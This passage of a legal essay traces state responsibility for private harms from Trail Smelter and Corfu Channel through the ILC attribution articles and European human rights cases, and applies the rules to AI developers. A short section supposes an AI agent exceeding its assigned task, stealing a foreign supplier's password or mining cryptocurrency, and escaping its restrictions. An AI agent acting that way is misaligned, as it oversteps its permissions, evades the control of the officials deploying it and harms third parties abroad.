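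The permanent regime of 1941, which used these findings, set maximum hourly emissions according to season, wind and air turbulence. When turbulence was bad and the wind unfavourable, the ore-roasting plants could release no untreated sulphur dioxide. The smelter also had to adjust its emissions to readings from an instrument at Columbia Gardens, six miles downstream. In the growing season, if the wind was unfavourable and the gas reached 0.3 parts per million for two consecutive twenty-minute periods, the smelter had to cut emissions by four tons of sulphur an hour, or stop them completely if turbulence was bad. The restriction lasted until three consecutive readings were at or below 0.2 parts per million. Rain or snow required a cut of two tons an hour.

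The company had to keep the original records and send monthly summaries to both governments, whose investigators could inspect the plant at any reasonable time. The smelter had to emit less than the maximum whenever prudent operation required it, so staying within the limits was not a complete defence. After 1942 either government could ask for changes. If the other refused, two scientists would decide, with a third joining if the two disagreed.

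The company was not a party to the convention or the arbitration. Canada had promised to take whatever action was necessary to carry out the decision, so it had to make the smelter follow the rules. Two states can therefore agree to put a private plant under detailed technical controls without making its owner a subject of international law. Canada and the United States could do this at Trail because they already knew the source of the harm, could measure it continuously and had given the arbitrators power to design a remedy. The arbitrators also wanted to keep the plant open. They rejected an American proposal for automatic payments whenever gas readings passed a set level, because they thought it would hamper the smelter unnecessarily.

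### How far the case is a precedent

Canada's consent weakens the case as a precedent. In 1938 the tribunal said that Canada had "assumed by the Convention an international responsibility" for the damage, so the United States did not have to prove that Canada had broken a general rule. In 1941 the tribunal went further and held that, apart from its treaty promises, Canada had a duty to see that the smelter's conduct met Canada's international obligations. It also noted that Canada had not questioned the general principle that a state must protect others from injurious acts by people in its jurisdiction, which the tribunal traced through decisions from the Alabama onwards. The 1941 rule is therefore a statement about general international law, but no government had seriously argued against the principle behind it.

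The rule's sources are also poor evidence of what states accepted as custom in 1941. The arbitrators knew of no international decision on air or water pollution. The convention told them to apply American law as well as international law, and they avoided choosing between them by finding that the two agreed. Their main authority on air pollution was Georgia's suit against two copper companies in Tennessee, which were private firms and not a state. American states also belong to a federation with a supreme court over them, unlike the United States and Canada. The arbitrators answered that they could reasonably follow such cases by analogy where international law had no contrary rule, which is a fair way to fill a gap in the law.

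Scholars also disagree about whether the rule requires care or imposes strict liability, under which a state pays for the harm however careful it was. The wording gives some support to strict liability, since the rule does not mention diligence. The tribunal also held Canada responsible "for the conduct of the Trail Smelter", which is hard to reconcile with Janes, where Mexico was responsible only for its own failure. And the tribunal decided that an indemnity would be due for future damage even if the smelter followed every operating rule. But a state can hardly "permit" something it could not reasonably have known about or stopped, and the tribunal described Canada's duty as seeing to it that the smelter was run properly. The tribunal also cited a Swiss case about a shooting range near a cantonal boundary, where the court had refused to require the removal of all danger.

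The duty-of-care reading fits the earlier cases better. Samuel (2022), in *The Legal Character of Due Diligence*, treats due diligence as normally a matter of means rather than results, and liability despite full compliance would not fit that description. But the part of the award on liability despite compliance answered a question in the convention about compensation, and payment depended on a further arrangement between the two governments. The tribunal did not need to examine how well Canada had supervised the company and never did so, so the award cannot settle whether Canada would have been liable if it had regulated the smelter carefully and the fumes had still crossed the border. The International Law Commission drew on Trail Smelter when it wrote its 2001 rules on preventing transboundary harm, but it chose a duty of care.

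## What a state must have known: Corfu Channel and the Tehran hostages, 1949 to 1980

Canada could not deny knowing about the smoke from Trail. Other governments do claim that they did not know of a danger on their territory, and the injured state usually cannot search their files to disprove it. The ICJ dealt with this defence in its first case, Corfu Channel, after mines in Albanian waters killed British sailors. In 1980 it ruled on the conduct of Iran, which plainly knew of the danger to the American diplomats held by militants in Tehran.

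### The explosions of October 1946

The North Corfu Channel runs between the Greek island of Corfu and the Albanian coast. The British navy swept a route through it for mines in October 1944 and found none when it checked again early in 1945. In May 1946 an Albanian battery fired at two British cruisers in the channel, and Albania demanded that foreign ships ask permission before entering its waters. Britain insisted that it had a right of passage. On 22 October it sent two cruisers and two destroyers through, partly to test how Albania would react.

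The destroyer Saumarez struck a mine off the Bay of Saranda shortly before three in the afternoon. The Volage took it in tow and struck another mine. The explosions killed 44 men and wounded 42, according to *Dissenting opinion by Judge Azevedo* (1949). Three weeks later, British minesweepers entered Albanian waters without Albania's consent and cut loose 22 moored mines of a German type. The mines' condition showed that they had been laid recently and were not left over from the war.

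The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949), usually called the Corfu Channel judgment, held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five. It also held unanimously that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty by sweeping the mines. Britain had argued that it needed to secure the evidence before somebody removed it. The Court replied that only the most powerful states could use such a right, and that it had no place in international law. A state that suffers harm therefore cannot send its navy to collect proof, so the other evidence it may rely on matters more.

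### Why the Court did not need a culprit

Britain had three theories. It formally maintained that Albania had laid the mines, but it offered no evidence, and Albania had no navy. Britain put more effort into showing that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance. Karel Kovacic, a former Yugoslav naval officer, testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto the two ships at the port of Sibenik in mid-October. The Court sent naval experts to Sibenik to check his account. It concluded that what he had seen did not prove what the ships had done off Saranda, and that such a serious charge against a state required more certainty.

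The judges therefore treated the minelayers as unknown. Britain's third theory was that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. That theory was enough, because the two governments had asked the Court whether Albania was responsible for the explosions, and a coastal state that knows of a minefield can warn ships about it, whoever laid it.

### What control of territory proves

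Britain had no direct evidence of what Albanian officials knew. The Court refused to presume that Albania knew of the mines just because they were in its waters. It held that a state's control over its territory does not establish that the state knew or ought to have known of every unlawful act there. By itself, control "neither involves prima facie responsibility nor shifts the burden of proof", which remained with Britain.

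But a state's control over its territory affects how a claimant may prove what the state knew. A foreign victim often cannot obtain direct proof because the state has exclusive control within its borders, so the Court allowed the victim "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The inferences must leave no room for reasonable doubt. They carry special weight when several linked facts lead to a single conclusion.

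The Court added that a state may have to explain an unlawful act on its territory and cannot simply answer that it knows nothing. Up to a point, it may also have to describe how it used the means it had to investigate. The Court did not say that a poor explanation would be enough to make the state responsible.

The facts that persuaded the majority concerned Albania's behaviour and the view from its coast.

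- Albania had watched the channel closely since at least May 1946, and had twice used gunfire to enforce its claims. A stand-in coastal commander testified that look-outs had orders to report every movement.
- In November Albania complained to the United Nations about the British minesweepers but did not protest against the minefield, although whoever laid it without Albania's consent had seriously violated its sovereignty.
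- It did not notify shipping of the mines after their discovery or open an investigation. Greece had set up an inquiry into the explosions immediately.
- The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore. The minelayers had set out two careful rows, which would have kept them in the area for between two and two and a half hours.
- In January 1949 the Court's experts sent a blacked-out motor vessel past St George's Monastery, the site of an Albanian look-out post, on a moonless night. Observers heard it at 1,800 metres and could see it up to about 1,900 metres away.

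The experts thought that if coastguards kept a normal watch at three points in normal weather, they must have noticed the minelaying. Albania admitted to having posts at only two of them, the monastery and Cape Kiephali. The Court relied on those two and concluded that nobody could have laid the minefield without the Albanian government's knowledge.

### The dissenting judges' reply

*Dissenting opinion by Judge Badawi Pasha* (1949) objected that Britain had used the same facts to argue that Albania had connived with Yugoslavia. If they were too weak to prove connivance, he reasoned, they could not prove knowledge that was merely a consequence of it. This goes too far, since a government can know about an operation it did not help plan. But he was right that, without a plot between governments, the British case depended on Albanian look-outs having seen the mines being laid. British counsel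 had conceded that the local authorities might have seen and heard nothing.

The visibility test was weaker evidence than it sounds. *Dissenting opinion by Judge Krylov* (1949) noted that the observers were expecting the boat and knew when it had left Saranda. The mine nearest the monastery was 2,000 metres away, slightly beyond the distance at which they had lost sight of the boat. Nobody knew which night the minelayers had come or what the weather had been. Judge Zoričić added, in a declaration attached to the judgment, that look-outs who saw a ship pass would not necessarily realise that it was about to lay mines. But the minelayers must at some point have passed within about 500 metres of the shore, and a coastguard with orders to report every movement did not need to know what a strange ship was doing in order to report it.

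Albania's behaviour after the explosions is less convincing evidence. Ečer, the judge Albania had appointed for the case, offered innocent explanations for most of it in his dissent (*Dissenting opinion by Judge ad hoc Ečer*, 1949). Albania knew that an international mine clearance board was responsible for announcing minefields, so it could have left the announcement to the board. It had also agreed in principle to a sweep of the channel and proposed a joint commission to define the area, but the majority did not count this in its favour. Ečer would have accepted an inference only if the facts allowed no other rational conclusion. A government may stay silent after an explosion because it has guilty knowledge, but also because it is inexperienced and expects to be blamed. The majority's finding therefore depends mainly on whether the minelaying was visible from the coast, and so on the weather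 on the night it took place, a date nobody could establish.

### The duty to warn

The Court held that Albania should have notified shipping of the minefield and warned the approaching British ships. It based these duties on elementary considerations of humanity, on the freedom of maritime communication, and on the principle that a state must not "allow knowingly" any use of its territory that violates other states' rights.

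The Court found that Albania had broken the law by failing to warn anyone about the mines. It did not find a breach in letting the minelayers in or leaving the mines there, though lawyers usually quote the obligation about territory as the rule of the case. The difference matters for a state with little power over a danger. Albania had only a few launches and motor boats and could hardly have cleared a minefield, but it could have told ships to stop.

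The judges did not know when Albania had learned of the mines, so they assumed the latest possible date, the night before the explosions. On that assumption, a general notice to all shipping might have been impossible. But a look-out reported the British ships at about one o'clock on 22 October, almost two hours before the first explosion, and the authorities did nothing in that time. Albania's counsel had accepted that his country would be responsible if it had known early enough to give a warning. Judge Krylov doubted that Albania could have warned the ships that day, because he thought the coastguards lacked the time and the equipment.

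No treaty imposed this duty on Albania. The Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines applied in wartime, and Albania had never joined it. The Court could still find a duty in general principles, which helps anyone who argues that older law already covers a new danger. Azevedo defended a broad version of this approach. No known precedent matched the facts, he wrote, and nobody could list every wrongful act in advance. He argued that states had to meet a standard of conduct towards one another that depended on the conditions of international life at the time.

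### A debt that took until 1996 to settle

Britain originally claimed £875,000. In December 1949 the Court awarded it £843,947, of which £700,087 was for the Saumarez. Albania denied that the Court had the power to set the amount, did not take part in the compensation proceedings and did not pay.

Britain then sought payment from Albanian gold that German forces had taken from Rome during the war and the Allies had recovered. Italy claimed it too. In 1954 the ICJ declined to rule on the Italian claim because Albania was not a party to the case, and the gold stayed in London. In 1992, after Albania's communist government fell, Albania agreed to pay Britain two million dollars and Britain agreed to the return of the gold. They completed the exchange in 1996.

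### Tehran: the failure to protect

On 4 November 1979 several hundred militants overran the American embassy in Tehran. Others seized the consulates in Tabriz and Shiraz the next day. *Aspects of the Case concerning United States Diplomatic and Consular Staff* (Röling, 1980) reports that the militants took the diplomats and two other Americans, a teacher and a businessman, hostage. The United States began proceedings on 29 November. Iran did not appear, and in letters to the Court it called the hostages a marginal part of a long history of American interference.

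The International Court of Justice's *United States Diplomatic and Consular Staff in Tehran* (1980) divided the events into two phases. In the first, the attack itself, the militants were private actors. Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's revolutionary leader, had urged students a few days earlier to step up their attacks on the United States, but the Court did not read this as an order to seize the embassy. His congratulations afterwards did not make the attack an act of Iran either.

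Iran was nevertheless responsible from the start, because it failed to protect the embassy. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations requires a host state to take all appropriate steps to protect foreign missions from intrusion. Iranian officials knew of this duty, and the embassy telephoned for help during the attack. According to Quimbee's *The Diplomatic and Consular Staff Case (U.S. v. Iran)*, a summary for law students, Iranian forces arrived late and did not try to free the hostages.

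The Iranian authorities had the means to do more to protect the American embassy in Tehran. When an armed group seized it in February 1979, Iranian officials soon regained control and returned it to the Americans. On 5 November, the day after the embassy fell again, a crowd invaded the British embassy, and the authorities removed the crowd. These episodes made it difficult to blame Iran's inaction on the disorder that followed the revolution. Iran knew what it had to do and that the need was urgent, but it took no effective action.

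### Tehran: approval

On 17 November Khomeini decreed that the embassy and the hostages would remain as they were until the United States handed over the deposed Shah and returned his property, and other Iranian authorities endorsed the occupation. The Court held that this approval, and the decision to continue the detention, had turned the occupation into an act of the Iranian state and the militants into its agents. The International Law Commission later made such approval a ground for attributing conduct to a state.

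From then on Iran itself was holding diplomats prisoner, so its responsibility no longer depended on what its police might have done. Such approval is much more than inaction. The Mexican police chief who waited for horses in the Janes case had not approved of the murder. Similarly, a government that merely leaves a dangerous company alone has not adopted the company's conduct as its own.

The International Court of Justice found, by thirteen votes to two, that Iran had violated its obligations and was responsible. All fifteen judges ordered the hostages' release, and twelve held that Iran owed reparation. Iran released the last 52 hostages in January 1981 under a settlement that Algeria mediated. The United States withdrew the case that spring, before the Court had set the amount of reparation.

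### Actual knowledge, constructive knowledge and a duty to look

Actual knowledge means that officials knew of the danger. Constructive knowledge means that they ought to have known, because a reasonably careful government would have found out. An inference like the one in Corfu Channel is a way of proving actual knowledge. The judges' conclusion that Albania must have known about the mines was a finding of fact, whereas saying that it ought to have known would be a judgement about its care.

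The 1949 judgment can be read as requiring either actual knowledge or only that the state ought to have known. A duty not to allow something "knowingly" suggests actual knowledge. But when the Court refused to presume knowledge from territorial control, it referred to what a state "knew, or ought to have known", as if either might be enough in another case. The Court did not have to choose, partly because British counsel had formally conceded, as Badawi Pasha recorded, that Albania was not responsible unless it had knowledge. The Tehran judgment does not settle the question, because the Iranian authorities had actual knowledge from the embassy's telephone calls.

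Krylov reported that some of the judges in 1949 would have gone further and based Albania's responsibility on its lack of vigilance. He pointed out that this contradicted the majority's finding that Albania had been unusually vigilant. He thought international law did not require a coastal state to prevent secret minelaying, and that Albania's watch was adequate for a small country with limited resources. Badawi Pasha denied that states had a general duty of reasonable vigilance along their coasts. Even if they did, he wrote, a claimant would have to show that the lapse had caused the explosion, and a court would need to know what resources the state had.

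If states were responsible only for what they actually knew, and had no duty to find out, governments would benefit from not looking. Albania lost partly because it kept such a close watch on the channel. Without look-outs at Saranda, its knowledge of the mines would have been much harder to prove. A state's obligation to explain itself after an unlawful act reduces this advantage but does not remove it, because a government with no means of inquiry can explain little.

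Constructive knowledge reduces the advantage further, but how much depends on whether officials must go out and inspect or need only draw the obvious conclusion from reports already in their files. Oyarzábal, who wants the International Law Commission to analyse "ought to have known" more rigorously, argues that due diligence has historically included a good government's vigilance in identifying risks, as well as a response to actual notice. That favours some duty to look for risks. States have not settled the point, and UNIDIR lists the required level of knowledge among the open questions about cyber operations.

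A narrower duty, to investigate only once a government had some reason for suspicion, would be easier to reconcile with the cases. The government would not have to search its whole territory for dangers that nobody had reported. The Washington rules similarly obliged a neutral government to act once it had reasonable ground to believe that a ship was meant for war. The ICJ did not adopt or reject this narrower duty in either case.

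## When private conduct counts as the state's own, 1986 to 2001

An injured state can avoid most arguments about what a government knew by showing that the harmful conduct was the government's own. In the Tehran case, once Iran had adopted the occupation of the embassy as its own, it no longer mattered how well Iran had policed it. This approach usually fails with private companies, because the injured state must connect the government to the particular conduct that caused the harm.

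The International Law Commission's 2001 articles list the connections to a state that can make private conduct count as the state's own. The Commission treated the list as closed, so a state is not responsible for private conduct outside it unless the state has specifically agreed to be. States accepted such responsibility for private space activities in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, but no comparable treaty covers AI developers.

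Governments still disagree about whether to turn the articles into a treaty. The General Assembly's legal committee put off the decision again in November 2025 and will return to it in 2028, according to the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*. Some governments that oppose a treaty argued that the articles already largely reflect customary international law and that negotiations could unsettle them.

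### Officials, and companies with public powers

Article 4 contains the basic rule that the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state. A state's own law normally shows which bodies are its organs, but a state cannot escape responsibility by denying that status to a body that acts as one. After the Second World War, for example, a French-Italian commission held that Italy had to carry out its peace treaty in Sicily too, even though a decree of the autonomous Sicilian region had caused the dispute.

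Article 7 extends the rule to officials who exceed their powers or disobey orders. In the Caire case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman and, when they failed, took him to their barracks and shot him. A French-Mexican claims commission held Mexico responsible in 1929 because the officers had acted under cover of their rank and used the means it gave them.

Article 5 covers bodies that are not state organs but have legal power to exercise governmental authority. Their conduct counts as the state's only when they are using that authority. A private security firm that guards a prison may have powers to detain and discipline inmates, and when it uses them, its conduct is an act of the state. If a railway company has police powers, its arrests count as the state's conduct, but its ticket sales do not.

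The Commission did not define governmental authority, because societies differ over what governments should do. It would look at the content of the powers, how and why the state conferred them, and how far the company must account to the government for their use. But it called the category narrow. A law that, as part of the general regulation of society, merely permits an activity does not give a company public authority.

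### Instructions, direction and control

Article 8 applies to people and companies with no public status. Their conduct counts as the state's if they are "in fact acting on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" the state when they carry it out. Any one of the three is enough, and Mačák, a legal scholar who has applied Article 8 to cyber operations, argues that they are separate standards.

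Private conduct is simplest to attribute to a state when the state instructed it, as when a government recruits private "volunteers" and sends them on a mission in a neighbouring country. Control is harder to judge, because a state can pay, arm and advise a group without deciding what it does.

The ICJ ruled on this problem in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States over its support for the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. Nicaragua argued that everything the contras did was American conduct. The Court found no clear evidence that the United States controlled the contras so completely, in every field, that they were really acting on its behalf. It then considered the particular operations in which the contras had allegedly committed abuses. The abuses would count as American acts only if the United States had "effective control" of those operations. General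 control over a force that depended heavily on American help was not enough, because the contras could have committed the abuses without American direction. The United States was still responsible for its own support to them.

In 1999 the appeal judges of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, a UN court that tried individuals, adopted a looser test. They held that a state's "overall control" of an organised armed group was sufficient. The question arose because some charges against Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, applied only if the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on Yugoslavia's relationship with the Bosnian Serb forces. Under the test, the state had to help plan and supervise the group's military operations, not just finance and equip it, but did not need to have directed the particular crime. For individuals and unorganised groups, the judges still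 required specific instructions or later approval.

The International Law Commission noted that the Tadić judges were dealing with individual guilt and the laws of war, not state responsibility. Its commentary on Article 8 attributes conduct to a state only if the state directed or controlled the specific operation and the conduct was an integral part of it. But the Commission left the degree of control to be assessed case by case, so some uncertainty remained in 2001.

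The International Court of Justice's *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007), usually called the Bosnian Genocide judgment, returned to the effective control test. The case included the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed over 7,000 Bosnian Muslims, according to *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007). The Court accepted that overall control might help to classify a war, but rejected it as a test for state responsibility because it would make states answer for conduct too remote from the decisions of their own organs. It held that the massacre was not Serbia's act, but that Serbia had broken a separate duty to prevent it.

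Vice-President Al-Khasawneh dissented, preferring the overall control test where a state and an armed group share a criminal aim. His objection has some force, because under the stricter test a government can support a murderous group and avoid attribution by leaving the details to the group's commanders. On the majority's view, such a government may still be responsible for its own conduct, including its failure to prevent the group's crimes.

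The disagreement matters less for companies than for militias. Even under the Tadić test, a state would have to help plan and supervise the operations, and governments rarely do that for a commercial developer.

### Filling a gap, and adoption after the event

Article 9 covers people who exercise governmental authority without permission because the official authorities are absent or not functioning, in circumstances that call for somebody to exercise it. After the Iranian revolution, Revolutionary Guards carried out immigration and customs checks at Tehran airport. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal held in 1987 that their conduct was Iran's even if the new government had not authorised them, because the government must have known about it and had not objected.

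Under Article 11, private conduct can become a state's own if the state later acknowledges and adopts it. Approval alone is normally not enough, and the Commission pointed out that governments often endorse what others have done without accepting responsibility for it. A government could, however, adopt an act it had tried to prevent and deeply regretted, if it clearly accepted responsibility. A state can also adopt only part of the conduct.

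The Commission's less certain example was the capture of Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, in Buenos Aires in 1960. Israel's foreign minister, Golda Meir, called the captors a "volunteer group" and neither admitted nor denied her government's complicity. If they were acting on Israeli instructions, Article 8 applied. If that was in doubt, Israel's later trial of Eichmann could settle the matter.

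### The rules applied to a private AI developer

Suppose a privately owned company trains a frontier model, and its conduct harms people abroad. The company's home government could be connected to it in several ways.

| What the government does | Does the company's conduct become the state's? |
|---|---|
| Licenses or regulates the company | No. Permission to operate is not public authority. |
| Buys its models or services | No, but officials' own use of them is state conduct. |
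| Holds shares in it | Not by itself, even if the state owns the whole company. |
| Delegates a public function to it | Yes, when the company is performing that function. |
| Directs a particular operation | Yes, for that operation. |
| Endorses its conduct afterwards | Only if the government adopts the conduct as its own. |

A state's decision to license a company is an act of the state, although the licence does not make the company its agent. Official guidance to an industry is also an act of the state, as the International Law Commission noted. A foreign government could therefore complain about a regulator's own conduct in carelessly approving a model, if it could identify a duty that the approval had breached.

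If an army buys a targeting system and its officers use it to attack a hospital, the attack is the state's act under Article 4. The supplier's separate decision to sell the system to a criminal gang would not be the state's act, because the army's purchase may give the government some influence over the supplier but not control of its other business.

International law generally treats a company as separate from its shareholders, even when a shareholder is a state. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal refused to attribute to Iran one seizure of property by its national oil company, because nobody had proved that the government had used its ownership to direct the seizure. In other cases the tribunal did attribute a company's conduct to Iran, on evidence that the government had used its ownership or control to obtain a particular result. A government that owned shares in a developer, whether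 a tenth or all of them, would therefore be responsible under Article 8 if it used them to make the company release a model for an unlawful purpose, but not simply because it received dividends.

Some arbitrators in disputes between foreign investors and states have been more willing to look at the wider relationship between the state and the company. Lexology, a legal information service, reports that they often examine ownership, financing and influence over management, and that the tribunal in Bayindir v Pakistan suggested that investment cases might require a different level of control. A later tribunal, in Oschadbank v Russia, took a similar view but did not need a lower threshold to decide the case. These decisions might help a claimant against a state-owned AI company, but they would be of little help against one that has private shareholders and makes its own decisions.

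If a statute let a developer decide visa applications, for example, that delegation would be enough to make the developer's refusals acts of the state, even if it exceeded its statutory powers. A chatbot that the same company sells to the public would remain a private product.

If an intelligence agency told a developer to break into a foreign ministry's network, that direction would be enough to make the intrusion an act of the state. A general request to strengthen national cyber defences would not make every later intrusion by the company an act of the state. The claimant would need evidence linking officials to the intrusion itself, which may be very hard to obtain if the operation was secret.

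If the company broke into the foreign network on its own initiative, a minister's congratulations would probably not make the intrusion the state's own conduct. But the government might adopt the intrusion if it announced that the operation was now its own and ordered the company to keep the access open.

Article 9 could apply if a developer took over border checks after a government collapsed. It does not cover a company that writes its own safety rules when parliament has passed none. The Commission had in mind revolutions, wars and occupations, and a company that tests its own product is not exercising governmental authority.

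### When an AI agent does something nobody intended

An AI agent is a program that works toward a goal in a series of steps, such as searching files, writing code and logging into other systems. It may take a step that neither its developer nor its user wanted. The articles have no category for such software. The Commission wrote that an act of the state must involve an action or omission by "a human being or group". A claimant therefore has to connect the agent's step to people, such as those who deployed it, gave it access or failed to stop it.

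If a private company runs an AI agent for its own purposes, a mistake by the agent does not make the agent's conduct any more attributable to the state. The government is even less likely to have directed an act that surprised the company.

If a ministry runs the agent, the people who chose to use it are already officials. Suppose the ministry tells the agent to search a suspect's computer, and the agent also enters a hospital's network in another country. The ministry could argue that no official decided on the second intrusion, but it chose the tool and set its permissions, and under Article 7 it could not disown a human investigator who exceeded instructions. Lack of intent would not necessarily help the ministry either, because the International Law Commission did not make fault a general condition of responsibility. Intent matters only if the particular obligation requires it, as the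 prohibition of genocide does.

The difficult case is a private company that uses an AI agent on a government's instructions. If the instructions were lawful, the state does not generally assume the risk that the company will carry them out unlawfully. The Commission would ask whether the unlawful act was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. An agent assigned to test a ministry's network might steal a password from a foreign supplier to get in. The theft looks incidental because it served the assigned task. Using the supplier's computers to mine cryptocurrency would clearly go beyond that task.

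If the state had effective control of the operation, the conduct is still the state's even when the people carrying it out ignore particular instructions. Officials who choose an AI agent's targets, set its permissions and can shut it down probably have such control, even though they cannot foresee every step it takes. A government could argue that nobody controlled the agent once it had escaped its restrictions, and no international court has ruled on this point. That argument is weaker if the officials knew that the agent might escape and used it anyway.

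### How much care, and when a breach occurs

If the company's conduct cannot be attributed to the state, the claimant must rely on the state's own failure to act. The articles give limited help here because they do not specify how much care a state owes. The International Law Commission explained that standards of fault, negligence and due diligence differ from one obligation to another, and it adopted no presumption in favour of any of them.

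Under Article 14(3), a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs, and the breach lasts for as long as the event continues and remains contrary to the obligation.

The Commission used the fumes from Trail as an example of a breach that would continue until the pollution stopped. By contrast, it said, a duty to keep certain information from being published may have no further purpose once the information is out. A leak of a model's weights, the numerical values that determine how it works, is more like the second case. Once copies are circulating, a duty only to prevent the leak can no longer achieve anything, though the state may have other duties to limit the damage.

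Preparing a harmful act is not usually a breach either. From November 1991 to October 1992, Czechoslovakia built works on its own territory to divert the Danube. The ICJ held that Czechoslovakia committed the wrongful act only when it diverted the river, because until then it could have abandoned the plan. The case was about a state's own project, but the reasoning suggests that a government does not breach a duty to prevent an AI disaster merely by letting a company train a dangerous model.

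States can avoid this delay by agreeing to a treaty that requires them to enact a particular law. A state that fails to enact the law is already in breach, and the other parties do not have to show that anyone has suffered damage.

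## Human rights duties to regulate dangerous private activities, 1988 to 2026

Human rights law can also require a state to pass protective laws, even when no treaty describes those laws. Governments wrote the right to life into treaties mainly to stop officials from killing people, but someone who dies in a preventable factory explosion has also been deprived of that right. Two regional courts have done the most to develop these duties to protect people, known as positive obligations. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights hears cases under the American Convention on Human Rights, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears cases under the European Convention, which binds 46 states. Unlike the widow in the Janes case, victims can start these proceedings themselves, usually against their own government.

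### The disappearance of Manfredo Velásquez

On 12 September 1981 armed men in civilian clothes seized Manfredo Velásquez, a student, in a car park in Tegucigalpa, Honduras. He was one of 100 to 150 people who disappeared in the country from 1981 to 1984. On 29 July 1988 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that the kidnappers had acted under cover of public authority, so the kidnapping was Honduras's own act.

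The judges added that Honduras would have been responsible even without that finding, because its authorities had done nothing effective about the disappearance. They wrote that when a private or unidentified person violates someone's rights, the state may be responsible "not because of the act itself, but because of the lack of due diligence" in preventing the violation or responding to it. A state must organise its whole apparatus of government so that it can prevent, investigate and punish violations. But a violation does not by itself prove that the state failed to prevent it, and a state that investigates seriously does not breach its duty merely because the investigation fails. Honduras's investigation was not serious, because the courts processed none of the petitions for Velásquez's release and the government left the inquiry to the armed forces, who were the suspects.

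The kidnappers were state agents, so the judges did not need the passage about private people to decide the case. But that passage became the usual starting point for later claims about private violence.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights also gave claimants more help with proof than the ICJ had given Britain in Corfu Channel. It held that a state cannot rely on a complainant's failure to produce evidence that the complainant could obtain only with the state's cooperation. It was willing to treat a state's silence or evasive answers as an admission, unless other evidence pointed the other way.

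### A real and immediate risk

The Strasbourg court's best-known test comes from a shooting in London in March 1988. A teacher named Paget-Lewis, who had become obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, wounded the boy and killed his father. The family said the police had missed several chances to stop Paget-Lewis.

In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that the authorities must take every reasonable step against a "real and immediate risk to life" if they knew or should have known about it. Constructive knowledge is therefore enough, a question the ICJ had left open in 1949. The European Court also rejected the British government's argument that only gross negligence or wilful disregard would breach the duty, a standard close to the one in the Neer case.

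The family still lost on the right to life, by seventeen votes to three. According to the Global Health and Human Rights Database's *Osman v. United Kingdom*, they could not identify a decisive stage at which the police knew, or ought to have known, that Paget-Lewis posed such a risk. The judges also limited the duty. Police Human Rights Resources' *Osman v. The United Kingdom* quotes them as saying that it must not place an "impossible or disproportionate burden" on the authorities, who have to choose priorities and cannot predict everything people do.

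The Osman test works best when officials know of a particular threat to particular people. It is less useful for hazardous industries, where nobody can predict who will die, so the Court has added a duty to regulate such activities.

### The rubbish tip at Ümraniye

Istanbul's councils had used a rubbish tip in the Ümraniye district since the early 1970s, when the nearest settlement was about 3.5 kilometres away. People later built houses without permission as close as fifty metres from the refuse. Maşallah Öneryıldız built his in 1988.

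In April 1991 the district council asked a court to have experts inspect the tip. On 7 May the experts reported that the tip broke the national waste regulations and had no means of preventing a methane explosion. The city council and two district councils asked for the report to be set aside but never pursued their objections. The Prime Minister's Environment Office urged the local authorities to fix the problems. In November 1992 the city council opposed the Ümraniye mayor's request for a court order closing the tip, citing its redevelopment plans. On 28 April 1993 the methane exploded, and a landslide of refuse buried about ten houses. Thirty-nine people died, including nine of Öneryıldız's relatives.

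In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), Turkey argued before the European Court of Human Rights that the danger had not been immediate, that Öneryıldız had knowingly built illegally beside a tip, and that a government could not move a settlement or a waste site overnight. The judges replied that several authorities had known of the explosion risk since at least 27 May 1991, when they received a report on it. Officials had also tolerated the settlement for years, taxed its residents and charged them for public services. The judges accepted that local authorities had to set their own priorities, but found that a gas-extraction system would have been effective without costing the state too much, and that Turkish regulations already required one.

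The European Court of Human Rights said that the duty to protect life covers any activity that may endanger it, public or private. For dangerous activities, it requires:

- rules suited to the activity and its level of risk, covering licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision;
- an obligation on everyone concerned to take practical measures to protect people;
- public access to information about the danger;
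- procedures for finding technical shortcomings and mistakes by those in charge;
- after a fatal accident, a prompt, independent inquiry that the authorities open on their own initiative and that can lead to criminal penalties if its findings justify them.

This is much more specific than a general duty to take reasonable care. Turkey already had safety regulations, but it broke the Convention because the tip had operated in breach of them and without any coherent system of supervision. Telling the residents about the methane would not have been enough either, because people living below a tip cannot easily move away. In the Corfu Channel, by contrast, Albania could have met its duty by warning ships, which could then have turned back.

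The judges found a separate violation in the criminal proceedings that followed. Investigators had worked quickly and identified the authorities at fault, but the criminal court convicted two mayors only of negligence in their duties and gave them suspended fines of about €9.70 each. The judges' demand for prosecution concerned cases in which officials fully understood a danger and did not use their powers to avert it, not every accidental death. They also said that public authorities are often the only bodies with enough knowledge to explain such accidents, which is less likely to be true when a private company runs the technology.

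### Private polluters and unproven harm

The Ümraniye tip was a municipal site, so its operators' conduct was the state's own. Other cases apply similar duties to private industry. In López Ostra v. Spain (1994), a plant treating waste from tanneries in Lorca was running without the required licence a few metres from a family's home. The Court held that Spain had violated the right to respect for private life and the home because the authorities had not struck a fair balance between the town's economic interests and the family's interests. It said pollution could violate that right even without seriously endangering anyone's health.

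Tătar v. Romania (2009) concerned a gold-processing plant at Baia Mare, where a dam failed in January 2000 and released water containing cyanide. A father who lived nearby could not prove that exposure had worsened his son's asthma. Romania still lost because it had not properly assessed the plant's risks or told residents about them. The judges relied partly on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify delaying reasonable protective measures.

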